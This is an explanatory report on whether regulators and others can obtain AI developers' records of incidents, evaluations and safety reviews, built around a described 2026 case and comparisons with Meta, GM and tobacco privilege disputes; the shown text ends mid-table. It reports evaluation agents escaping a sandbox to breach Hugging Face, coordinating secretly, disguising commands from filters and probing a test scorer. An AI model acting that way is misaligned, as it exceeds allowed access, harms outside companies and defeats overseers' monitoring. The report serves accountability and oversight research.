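# Access to AI developers' records of incidents, evaluations and safety reviews

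## What the records are and who holds them

Frontier developers, as laws usually call the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, produce a great deal of internal evidence about how safe those models are. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. They also hold safety reviews, in which staff weigh the evidence and decide whether to train a model further, use it inside the company or release it. Nearly all of these records stay with the company, and regulators, researchers and the public mostly see what it chooses to write up afterwards. A series of events in the summer of 2026 showed that these write-ups can leave out a lot.

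### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents (models that use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one) carried out the attack from start to finish. The company detected the intrusion itself, logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and told law enforcement. It did not know whose model had been used in the attack.

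Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been running an internal evaluation of the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and of a more capable research model that it never intended to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards and relied on a sandbox, a closed computing environment without direct internet access. The models found previously unknown flaws in shared software in the sandbox, used them to reach the internet, and looked on Hugging Face for material that would help them pass the test. They were inside Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 to July 13.

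The scale of the incident became public only on August 26, when OpenAI released a technical report and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, released its own findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

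An incident is an event in which a model caused harm or escaped a control, though each law defines the term differently. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, agents in the same evaluation gained administrator control of the shared software in late June, and OpenAI took the software offline on July 5 after an outage. This was an incident under a definition that counts escapes from control, but if a law counts only injuries or large losses, it was a near miss at most, and a company could lawfully leave it out of its incident reports.

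### Six kinds of record

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) listed questions that OpenAI's short announcement of July 21 left unanswered: how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long the breach ran before anyone noticed, whether OpenAI had seen anything similar earlier, and how soon it warned the companies affected. OpenAI voluntarily answered several of these questions in August. The documents and data that would let anyone check the answers fall into six kinds.

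| Record | What a reader can learn from it | Status in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts and system logs | What the models did, in what order, and what reasoning they wrote down | Confirmed |
| Monitoring alerts | When the company first had a signal, and how staff responded | Confirmed |
| Post-incident analysis | Why the safeguards failed, and whether the fixes reach the cause | Published versions confirmed; internal working versions only usual |
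| Minutes of the risk or safety committee | Who knew of the risk, what they weighed and what they approved | Briefings and review confirmed; minutes only usual |
| Communications drafts with a timeline | What the company believed on a given day, and what it cut | Public updates confirmed; OpenAI's internal drafts only usual |
| Files of an outside evaluator or contractor | What an outsider found before the company edited the account | Confirmed |

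**Transcripts and logs.** METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each with the agent's raw chain of thought (the running text in which a model reasons before it acts), and from 1.2 million entries copied from the message board. These records are evidence of the models' motives. In July OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get the test solutions. After reviewing the transcripts, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's August account still gives the search for solutions as a primary motive. The two explanations suggest somewhat different changes to training, and nobody can judge between them without access to the transcripts.

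The transcripts are not perfect evidence either. METR estimated that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and that in around 7% of the transcripts an agent had at some point disguised the command it ran. It also had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents whose judgment it described as often unreliable. The developer does not hold every log, since Hugging Face has its own record of the same days from its own side. Some logs may not survive. Robinson (2026), who writes on electronic evidence, points out that the fullest account of an agent's actions may lie in system data that an organisation neither routinely keeps nor monitors.

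**Monitoring alerts.** OpenAI's July post credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. An alert on July 19 did set off the investigation that led to Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report lists two earlier alerts. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the same evaluation, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run. On July 5 a second alert led responders to the administrator-level compromise. OpenAI rebuilt the software and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, but by July 8 agents had reached the internet again. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access even earlier, in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The July post mentioned none of these missed signals, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs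 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with.

Even the August account has a gap that only the original alerts and tickets could fill. Responders identified the message board on June 27, but OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July 5 response, eight days later, were not aware of the board or its significance. The June 27 ticket, with its author, recipients and closing note, would probably show where the information stopped.

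**Post-incident analysis.** Hugging Face and OpenAI both published analyses. Hugging Face's technical post-mortem came out in late July, and Fortune (2026) reported from it that the agent had behaved cautiously and had mapped out what it could do without trying to break things. OpenAI's August report is far more detailed than its first post and includes some unflattering findings, such as that one training run had rewarded the kind of probing that later led to the breach. METR's standard for a complete inquiry, as The Decoder relays it, goes further and includes whether investigators can trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the cause. OpenAI said it was still reviewing, separately, how its staff respond to such warnings, so the published analysis covers the AI's behaviour more fully than the staff's. Such work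 normally also produces internal working versions, with the hypotheses that investigators dropped and the disagreements they settled, but OpenAI's public accounts do not describe them.

**Committee minutes.** Two bodies took part in the aftermath. The Safety Advisory Group is an internal panel of safety leaders that makes recommendations to management, and the Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI wrote in July that it was regularly briefing the board committee on new controls and how much they slowed research, and in August that the investigation and repairs had been subject to review through its safety governance processes. It did not say what either body asked or decided. Such meetings ordinarily produce minutes and briefing papers. An outsider would most want to see the records behind the decision to restart on July 7, two days after responders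 had found a serious compromise. Nobody may have taken that decision to a committee, which would itself be worth knowing.

A company's communications drafts may include its clearest plain-language account of an incident, a dated chronology filed with press material. The company normally needs this chronology before it issues a public statement, so that someone can check each sentence. OpenAI updated its public page on July 28, July 29 and August 26. The copy online in early August (OpenAI, 2026) included a promise of a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". The later copy omits that sentence and has a link to the finished findings at the top, probably because the promised report had by then appeared. Still, a web page that its owner can rewrite is a poor substitute for a dated record. Drafts of METR's report certainly existed, since METR has described how OpenAI commented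 on successive versions and redacted parts of the report.

Outside evaluators and contractors may also hold relevant records. METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim excerpts of model reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public version to thirty verbatim excerpts, and METR paraphrased others. Robinson describes how Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv, operated the test environments involved in incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer, and in a separate incident with OpenAI models. Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own environment. When a contractor runs a test, the first copy of the logs may be on the contractor's machines, and a request for only the developer's own files could miss it.

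### The teams that handle them

Before the breach OpenAI had described its incident response in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on their safety practices. The company wrote of "close coordination across research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams". In a large company the work usually divides along these lines:

- Researchers run the evaluation and have the transcripts first.
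- Engineers, including security engineers, look after the logs and receive the alerts.
- Safety staff write much of the analysis and prepare papers for the committees.
- Lawyers advise on what the company must disclose and often hire the outside experts.
- Communications staff draft the public account, and policy staff brief officials.

OpenAI named the teams in its answer but did not say how they divide the tasks, so its arrangement may differ. In its technical report, OpenAI counted CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, among the experts "retained to assist counsel".

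That phrase matters because of legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice (in the United States, attorney-client privilege). Where privilege applies, a company may refuse to hand over the communication, but others can still seek the underlying facts in other ways. A company can say that an expert assisted counsel without claiming privilege over everything the expert wrote, and CrowdStrike's involvement would make sense on security grounds alone.

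The June 27 alert could end up in many different records as it moves through these teams. It starts as a line in a monitoring tool, and a responder copies it into a ticket. It may then appear in a safety engineer's chronology, a memo to outside counsel, a slide for the board committee and a draft press statement. These documents differ in author, label and stated purpose, and any of those differences can change whether an outsider is entitled to read them. Reclassification means giving a record a label, author, purpose or holder that takes it outside a disclosure duty. It can happen without any intent to deceive. A lawyer who asks for a chronology in order to give advice is doing an ordinary job. But if the chronology in the lawyer's file is the only complete one, the effect on outsiders is much the same as if someone had hidden it.

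### Reporting, publishing and access

Public debate tends to run together three obligations that produce quite different documents.

A reporting duty requires a company to send an authority a specified account of an event without being asked. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", though Arnold and Llerena think it is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach qualified. They also note that state laws of this type require little more than the date and a brief summary. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. In both cases, the company writes the report as a new document and decides what goes into it.

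Under a duty to publish, a developer must make information available to everyone. SB 53 also imposes this kind of duty, requiring large frontier developers to post on their websites a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Publication lets outside experts look for mistakes that an agency might overlook. It also gives the company its strongest reason to write cautiously, because customers, competitors and opposing lawyers will all read the result.

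An access right is a power to inspect or obtain records that already exist, including ones the company would not have chosen to summarise. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, served civil subpoenas on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. It sought documents on several incidents in which the companies' agents had entered other organisations' systems. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages, which gives some idea of how hard it is for investigators to describe files they have never seen well enough that the company must produce them.

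California's attorney general was already using a similar power. Duball reported at the start of October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that the office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and the state sued on November 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. No court has tested the allegation. The larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and press accounts differ on whether it includes the Hugging Face incident. Grande (2026), in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, writes of at least 80 other incidents. The unreported events may have been trivial, or the two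 totals may rest on different definitions, and finding out would require reading the records of those events.

An investigator needs a legal rule that gives access to these records, and the rule can define them by where the company keeps them or by their content. If a law covers the incident reports of the safety team, for example, it may miss a chronology in the legal department or a timeline in a press draft. If it covers any document that records when staff learned of an escape and what they did next, it has to deal with lawyers' files, trade secrets and a very large number of documents.

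## How companies have kept safety records from outsiders

Any right of access has to work inside companies that already have habits for handling awkward information. Court rulings, an internal investigation and interviews with practitioners show how those habits have worked in other industries. A safety record can end up out of an outsider's reach in five main ways.

| Route | What goes in | What changes | What an outsider then sees |
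|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Research findings, or an analysis of what went wrong | A lawyer commissions or edits the work, and the company treats it as legal advice | An entry on a list of withheld documents, or only the edited version |
| Risk grading | A report of a dangerous event | Staff grade the event as something less than an incident | A routine complaint or repair, with no notice to the regulator |
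| Communications | A detailed internal account | Staff cut it down to a summary that managers approve | The summary |
| Outsourcing | Logs, test results and expert findings | A contractor makes or keeps the file | A truthful answer that the company has no such document |
| Not writing it down | What staff learned and concluded | People pass it on in calls and meetings, and nobody drafts a report | Nothing, unless someone can question the people who were there |

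Several of these methods can apply to the same event, as when a lawyer hires a contractor and asks for no written report. A company may also have a good reason for each of these steps. The cases below range from decades of proven fraud to an apparently unintentional classification mistake.

### Lawyers who commission or edit the research

American cigarette makers are the clearest proven case. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), a civil racketeering case, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for about fifty years. Their lawyers told scientists which research to do and which to avoid, vetted papers before publication, and made claims of privilege that Kessler called baseless. A power to demand documents is of limited use against this kind of control, because a court can order a company to hand over a hidden study but not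 one that lawyers stopped before it began.

The dispute over Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is more recent and far less settled. The District of Columbia sued the company under its consumer protection law in October 2023, and Meta began handing over documents the following January. In four of the documents, researchers discussed what Meta's lawyers had told them. When the District pointed this out in 2025, Meta took the documents back and claimed privilege. The District then alleged that Meta, on its lawyers' advice, had blocked research on young users and altered findings to frustrate investigations.

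Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read the four documents in private before ruling in October 2025, and summarised them in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two of them, researchers relayed advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators might use those passages. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation for executives on the harmful content that teenagers saw. All four were written between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits.

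Williams rejected two of the District's arguments, including that Meta had lost its privilege by describing the documents in too little detail on its privilege log. She accepted the third, which relied on the crime-fraud exception. Under that exception, privilege does not cover advice that a client uses to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause, and wrote that she was not deciding whether Meta had in fact acted on such advice. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

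Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. Two business associations, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, quote from both rulings in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees and found that the versions from both before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court in Los Angeles held that lawyers may advise on what a company studies next, how it characterises the results and whether it publishes them, so long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July 2026 the District of Columbia's appeal court left Williams' ruling in place without deciding that she was right. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*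 (2026), the court would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion.

The judges disagreed about how much an outsider has to show. Williams needed to see only that lawyers had advised researchers to change their work while related cases were pending, but the California judges wanted signs that evidence had been lost or concealed. The California judges' approach works for outsiders who know that an earlier version exists and ask for it, but most will not know that it exists.

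On August 25, 2026, jurors in a federal trial of claims by 29 states saw the full text of a disputed chat from July 7, 2023, apparently the last of the four D.C. documents. MLex (2026) reported from the courtroom that Instagram staff had been preparing slides on teenage safety for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, while at least six company lawyers edited them. The lawyers took out figures showing that teenagers saw eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate, and content on bullying, self-harm, hate and nudity at about 1.5 times the adult rate. One employee guessed that they "don't want a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. She also pasted in a lawyer's instruction to get the slides "buttoned up" so that they posed no litigation risk to Mosseri.

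Meta's witnesses gave a milder account. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, acknowledged that data had been removed from one slide, but The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that he later said it appeared on another. He also said the meeting led to protections for teenagers that Instagram launched in 2024. Mosseri testified that he had never encouraged anyone to bring him less information. If Fogu is right, the executives still received the data, and removing it from one slide mattered less than the chat suggests.

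The states obtained the full chat only on the day they showed it to the jury, more than three years after the employees wrote it. In May a magistrate judge had ruled the messages privileged but ordered Meta to produce the original slides, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). During the trial Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers overruled him because the hidden passages contained business advice, and privilege covers only legal advice. The next day Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17.1 billion, according to the case summaries in Law360's *In re*, so the trial ended without a verdict.

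Her criticism led to a much wider review in the related lawsuits by individuals and school districts. In October 2026 Meta agreed to re-review documents it had withheld, supervised by a special master, an independent person appointed by the court. *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let the company use an AI tool to re-review the 170,000 documents at issue. In their request for sanctions, the plaintiffs claimed that by mid-November Meta had itself concluded that it had wrongly withheld or redacted about 93 percent of the documents it had checked so far. *Demandantes piden sancionar a Meta por usar el secreto legal* (Infobae, 2026) relayed this figure from Reuters.

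That percentage applies only to files that Meta had held back or redacted, and the review was still running. Meta called the request a litigation tactic that inflated routine disputes, and had noted in earlier court papers that it had already produced more than 2.4 million documents. Both sides could be right, since a small share of a company's documents may include most of the ones that matter. Even if every error was innocent, the plaintiffs received tens of thousands of files three months before a trial and more than a year and a half after the court's deadlines.

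### An event graded as something less

A company can also miss a danger by putting it in the wrong category, even when no lawyer is involved. In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, stalling the engine and disabling the power steering, anti-lock brakes and airbags. For 11 years nobody inside the company saw a safety problem. By GM's own count, the switches caused more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

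GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why. His team held more than 350 interviews and reviewed more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Staff had known about the stalls from early on. In 2004 a Cobalt, one of the affected models, stalled on a GM test track when the driver's knee brushed the key fob. Joseph Taylor, the Cobalt programme's quality manager, was himself in a car that stalled while moving, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. He and others saw the stalls as a matter of convenience, or "customer convenience" in the report's words, according to ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* Staff did not connect the switch with airbags that failed to open.

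US law obliges a carmaker to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, when it identifies a safety defect. It has no such duty for a matter of convenience, which GM could handle through the committees that considered changes to cars already in production. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes two of these committees, one of which deliberately included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, so that someone would recognise when a fault affected other systems. An outsider who asked GM for its records of safety incidents in those years might well have received nothing about the switch, and the answer would have been honest by GM's own classification.

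The Los Angeles Times summed up the Valukas report's findings as "incompetence and neglect", which falls well short of a plot to deceive the regulator. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, thought the report too lenient. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objected that Valukas had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM itself had reported to NHTSA about the recalled cars. The regulator therefore had many individual claims, but probably not the engineering records that would have helped it trace some of them to a single part.

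Valukas' independence was also open to question because he chaired a law firm that served as GM's outside counsel (Insurance Journal, 2014). His report is labeled as protected by attorney-client privilege and by the work-product rule, which covers material that a company prepares because it expects litigation. Outsiders could read the report, the most thorough account of the failure, because GM chose to publish it despite those labels.

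### The approved summary

GM employees also had a practice of avoiding words that might attract the regulator's scrutiny, Valukas found, according to CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). A draft service bulletin, a notice that tells dealers how to handle a fault, warned that the cars could "stall", but the version that GM sent to dealers and NHTSA in December 2005 left the word out. A 2008 training presentation, made public with GM's consent order with NHTSA in May 2014, advised staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

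Some of this advice has a legitimate purpose. "Defect" has a specific legal meaning, and an engineer who uses it loosely may commit the company to a conclusion that nobody has reached. But "stall" is the plainest description of what the car did, and anyone at NHTSA who searched GM's bulletins for that word would have missed this one.

A company can also publish a reassuring summary and still claim privilege over the material behind it. In the D.C. case, the District argued that Meta had given up its privilege through public statements, including a 2021 interview in which its president of global affairs denied that the company hides research when it dislikes the implications. Williams rejected the argument, holding that general statements about a subject do not waive privilege unless they reveal the protected communication itself, or the company discloses part of it to gain an advantage in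 litigation.

OpenAI's first announcement of the Hugging Face breach was also an incomplete summary, because it omitted the alerts. The company disclosed them itself within weeks, a much better outcome than GM's, but outsiders learned of the alerts only when OpenAI chose to tell them.

### Outside experts and reports that nobody writes

The best evidence on outsourcing and on unwritten reports comes from cybersecurity. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022) report in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* that companies that suspect a break-in increasingly call a lawyer first. The lawyer then hires forensic investigators to examine the affected computers and coordinates the rest of the response. CrowdStrike, the security firm that later worked on the Hugging Face case, reported that outside counsel directed 49 percent of its investigations in 2020.

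For their full study, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers, in order to strengthen later claims of privilege or work-product protection, often do the following:

- tell the forensic firm not to recommend improvements to the client's defences
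- restrict direct communication between the forensic firm and the client
- insist on a forensic firm that has little familiarity with the client's networks
- limit who inside the company may see the findings
- refuse to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing.

These instructions make sense because a court is more likely to protect an expert's work if the expert was helping a lawyer give legal advice than if the expert was helping the company run its business. A list of recommended repairs or a report that the IT department uses looks like ordinary business work. A forensic firm that already worked for the company is harder to present as the lawyer's assistant.

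Schwarcz and colleagues also found that law firms increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. The findings then remain mainly in the investigators' working files and in the memories of the people who joined the calls. If a regulator asks the company for its analysis of the breach, the company can truthfully answer that none exists. This also hurts the company, because its engineers may never receive a full explanation of how the attacker got in, and the lawyer relaying information between them and the investigators may not understand it. One investigator recalled dealing with a corporate counsel who was a real estate attorney and knew nothing about the security standards for payment cards.

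The authors trace the practice to the first breaches that companies had to report publicly. Most involved customers' personal data, and legal costs and settlements were among the largest expenses, so insurers wanted a lawyer involved early. The practice then spread to ransomware attacks, where lawsuits are less common. State laws on data breaches also require companies to disclose only limited information, so a company that keeps its records out of court can often keep the rest private. The authors also offer a more cynical explanation, that the emphasis on confidentiality helps lawyers keep control of the work.

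Interviews can show that a practice exists and how the people involved explain it, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. The study is suitably cautious about harm, concluding that the practices "may impair" a company's ability to learn from an attack. The authors acknowledge that some judges have dismissed this concern. Still, insurers and forensic investigators each deal with many breaches, and they have less reason than a victim company to describe the process as better or worse than it is.

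### Advice to test AI models under privilege

Lawyers have recommended similar arrangements for AI, usually for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The most detailed published guidance is *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, which Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke wrote for the International Association of Privacy Professionals while President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force. They consider red teaming essential, but warn that good testing produces extensive records, which someone who later sues the company can use to show that it knew about a flaw and did too little. Companies may therefore hesitate to document their tests properly.

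They suggest splitting the work between two teams. One tests the model's general performance for business purposes. The other works under a lawyer's direction and looks for legal exposure, such as copyright infringement or discrimination in hiring. If the company uses outside testers for the legal work, its outside counsel should hire a different firm from the one that does the business testing, and the contract should state that the firm is helping the lawyer give legal advice. Reports should link each finding to a legal consequence. Only employees who need the results to deal with the legal risks should see them.

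The model for keeping such records from outsiders is the American retailer Target's response to its data breach. Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another at the direction of its lawyers, and a court treated the second as privileged.

Disclosing even a summary of privileged test results may waive the protection for the full results and for related documents. Eichen and colleagues therefore write that it is safest to disclose nothing from the testing to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure minimal and high-level. A developer that follows this advice has a legal reason to publish a vague summary, even if its staff would be happy to publish a detailed one.

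The paper offers no guarantees and notes that "no court has directly ruled" on privilege for AI red teaming. An opposing lawyer could still question employees about what the model can do, even if the employees learned it from a privileged report. Privilege is also harder to claim for tests of general performance that are not tied to a particular law.

Many of the most important evaluations of frontier models seem to be unprotected. A developer that tests every new model for hacking ability before release is doing routine technical work, and adding a lawyer to the email chain should not change that. But new AI laws may make the distinction less clear, because once a statute requires a developer to assess catastrophic risks, a lawyer can more plausibly describe the assessment as a check on legal compliance.

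The consultancy ITLawCo gives much the same advice in a marketing page about an imaginary company called AyEye. It recommends labelling findings as privileged and warns of "knowledge liability", the risk that a company's own discoveries will count against it in court. The page shows that consultants are selling the idea, but it is not evidence of what any developer does.

### What is known about frontier developers

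Published advice cannot show whether the companies that train the most capable models follow it, and less is public about those companies. CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's lawyers after the Hugging Face breach, in a role that resembled the arrangement Schwarcz and colleagues describe. But the breach lawyers in the study tried to avoid written reports, whereas OpenAI published one and let METR publish another. OpenAI limited what METR could quote, citing intellectual property rather than privilege.

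The only evidence that a company has used risk grading to keep records from outsiders is California's untested allegation that OpenAI reported far fewer losses of control to the public than to investigators. OpenAI may have chosen to grade awkward events as minor, but that is one of several possible explanations. Hiring a contractor such as Irregular to run test environments is a normal way to buy specialist testing, so it is weak evidence that a company wants to hide records.

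Courts have already dealt with claims of privilege in AI litigation. In a copyright case about the training of Meta's models, authors challenged the redactions in a company document and argued that the crime-fraud exception applied. A magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in a *Discovery Order* of September 2025. The dispute did not concern safety records. The Meta documents about teenagers are closer to safety records because they concern research on harm, but they come from its social media business, and it would be unfair to assume that its AI researchers work under the same instructions.

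This evidence does not show whether any frontier developer has put an evaluation under legal privilege, or downgraded an incident, to keep it from outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, and a well-run privilege arrangement would be hard to see from outside. Better evidence may come from the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas and California's lawsuit, because a company that withholds documents from such demands usually has to list them.

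### Concealment and ordinary legal caution

Companies have good reasons to involve lawyers soon after an incident. The company has to work out whether it must report the incident, which other companies to warn, and what it may share with the police. Staff are more likely to tell a lawyer the whole story if it will stay confidential, and a lawyer who knows the whole story can talk the company out of breaking the law. Williams set out this justification at length in the D.C. ruling before she decided against Meta.

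The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice also point out that lawyers routinely mark passages in which one employee's speculation reads like the company's conclusion, or in which someone writes "this is negligence" without knowing the term's legal meaning. Such corrections can make a record more accurate. The associations argue that if advice counts as misconduct whenever it makes a later case harder to prove, very little corporate legal advice will stay private. They have a point about Williams' order, which relies heavily on the word "obfuscate", because a hostile reader could apply that word to a good deal of honest editing.

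Looking at what happened to the information makes it easier to tell caution from concealment. A lawyer who corrects a sentence but leaves the data in place has done something different from one who removes the data or stops the study. It also matters whether the original survives and whether the people responsible for the decision still received it. By these measures the tobacco lawyers were concealing evidence, as Kessler concluded after hearing both sides. The Meta case is harder to judge. Lawyers cut figures from a slide, but the earlier version survives and a witness testified that the figures stayed in the deck. Most of the breach lawyers in the cybersecurity study seem to have been protecting their clients in the usual way, with worse security as a side effect.

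An outsider can rarely make this distinction, since the evidence of intent is usually in the disputed documents. The District of Columbia could invoke the crime-fraud exception only because Meta had handed over the four documents before claiming them back. Even then, the District's lawyers had to argue partly from their memory of the documents.

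## What current AI laws require developers to hand over

As of December 2026, AI laws mostly require developers to write a new report after certain events. This is weaker than giving regulators a right to developers' safety records from the start, which would spare them from needing the luck that the District of Columbia had in the Meta case. What a government learns under the current laws depends on how the law defines those events, what the report must contain and what the authority can demand afterwards.

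METR compares four such laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, so neither covered the incidents of 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The state laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU threshold is a tenth of that, and the AI Office may add or exempt individual models.

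### The state definition of a critical safety incident

The three state laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident". As the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) sets out the California text, it has four categories:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
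- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two further conditions.

The first and third categories do not cover the Hugging Face breach, because it injured nobody. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the everyday sense, but the state laws count a loss of control only if someone is physically hurt. The same condition applies to stolen weights, so a developer might have nothing to report even if a foreign government copied its best model.

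In these laws, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes. The list includes cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself, so the breach was a listed kind of event, but its harm was far below the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, reads the second category as covering only harm on that scale. On that reading, an autonomous attack that caused $900 million in damage and hurt no one would not qualify either.

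Arnold and Llerena examined the remaining category, deception, in July. They thought the breach might satisfy each element, but found it far from clear that it satisfied all of them.

The model must first have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything, and they may simply have been using every available means to finish a task. In August METR found that agents had disguised their commands in around 7% of transcripts, which makes deception easier to argue. A developer could still reply that the agents were getting past a technical filter and were not trying to mislead anyone.

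The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, but as far as outsiders know, the company had not planned for an attack on a real business. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition.

The last condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which they consider the hardest to satisfy. The financial harm was limited, and a breach of one company's servers is far less severe than 50 deaths. But METR later documented about 700 agents working together on the attack, which a reasonable person could call a material increase in risk. The laws have no measure of what is material.

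The developer is the first to judge whether an event must be reported, and usually the only one. It has most of the facts, but also some reason to decide that no report is required. If it decides that an event does not qualify, the reporting rules do not require it to tell the state that it considered the question. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that this order is backwards, because officials often need a report before anyone can work out whether an incident involved deception or a greater risk to the public.

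SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models, those above the 10^26 threshold, and encourages them for smaller ones. LawAI notes that public data does not confirm whether the unreleased model behind most of the breach is above the threshold. This may not have mattered in July, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. It will matter more as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power.

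New York's RAISE Act may make it harder for developers to delay reporting. California's deadline runs from when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that investigates slowly can say it has not discovered one yet. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the RAISE Act requires a report whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. However, both laws cover the same four categories of incident, so New York's firmer standard would not have helped with a breach that fits none of them.

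### The EU definition of a serious incident

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to report "relevant information about serious incidents". They must do so "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty doesn't require a death or a minimum dollar amount of damage, but it relies on a definition of "serious incident" that legislators wrote for a different purpose.

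Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system, meaning a product set up for some use, but Article 55 covers models, the trained components inside such products. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) explains that the mismatch arose because the original proposal covered only systems. Legislators added a part on models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but did not change the definition.

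Under that definition an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes, which the law firm Latham & Watkins lists. The Hugging Face breach fits them badly:

| Outcome in Article 3 | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to someone's health | None |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face does not yet count as critical infrastructure in EU law |
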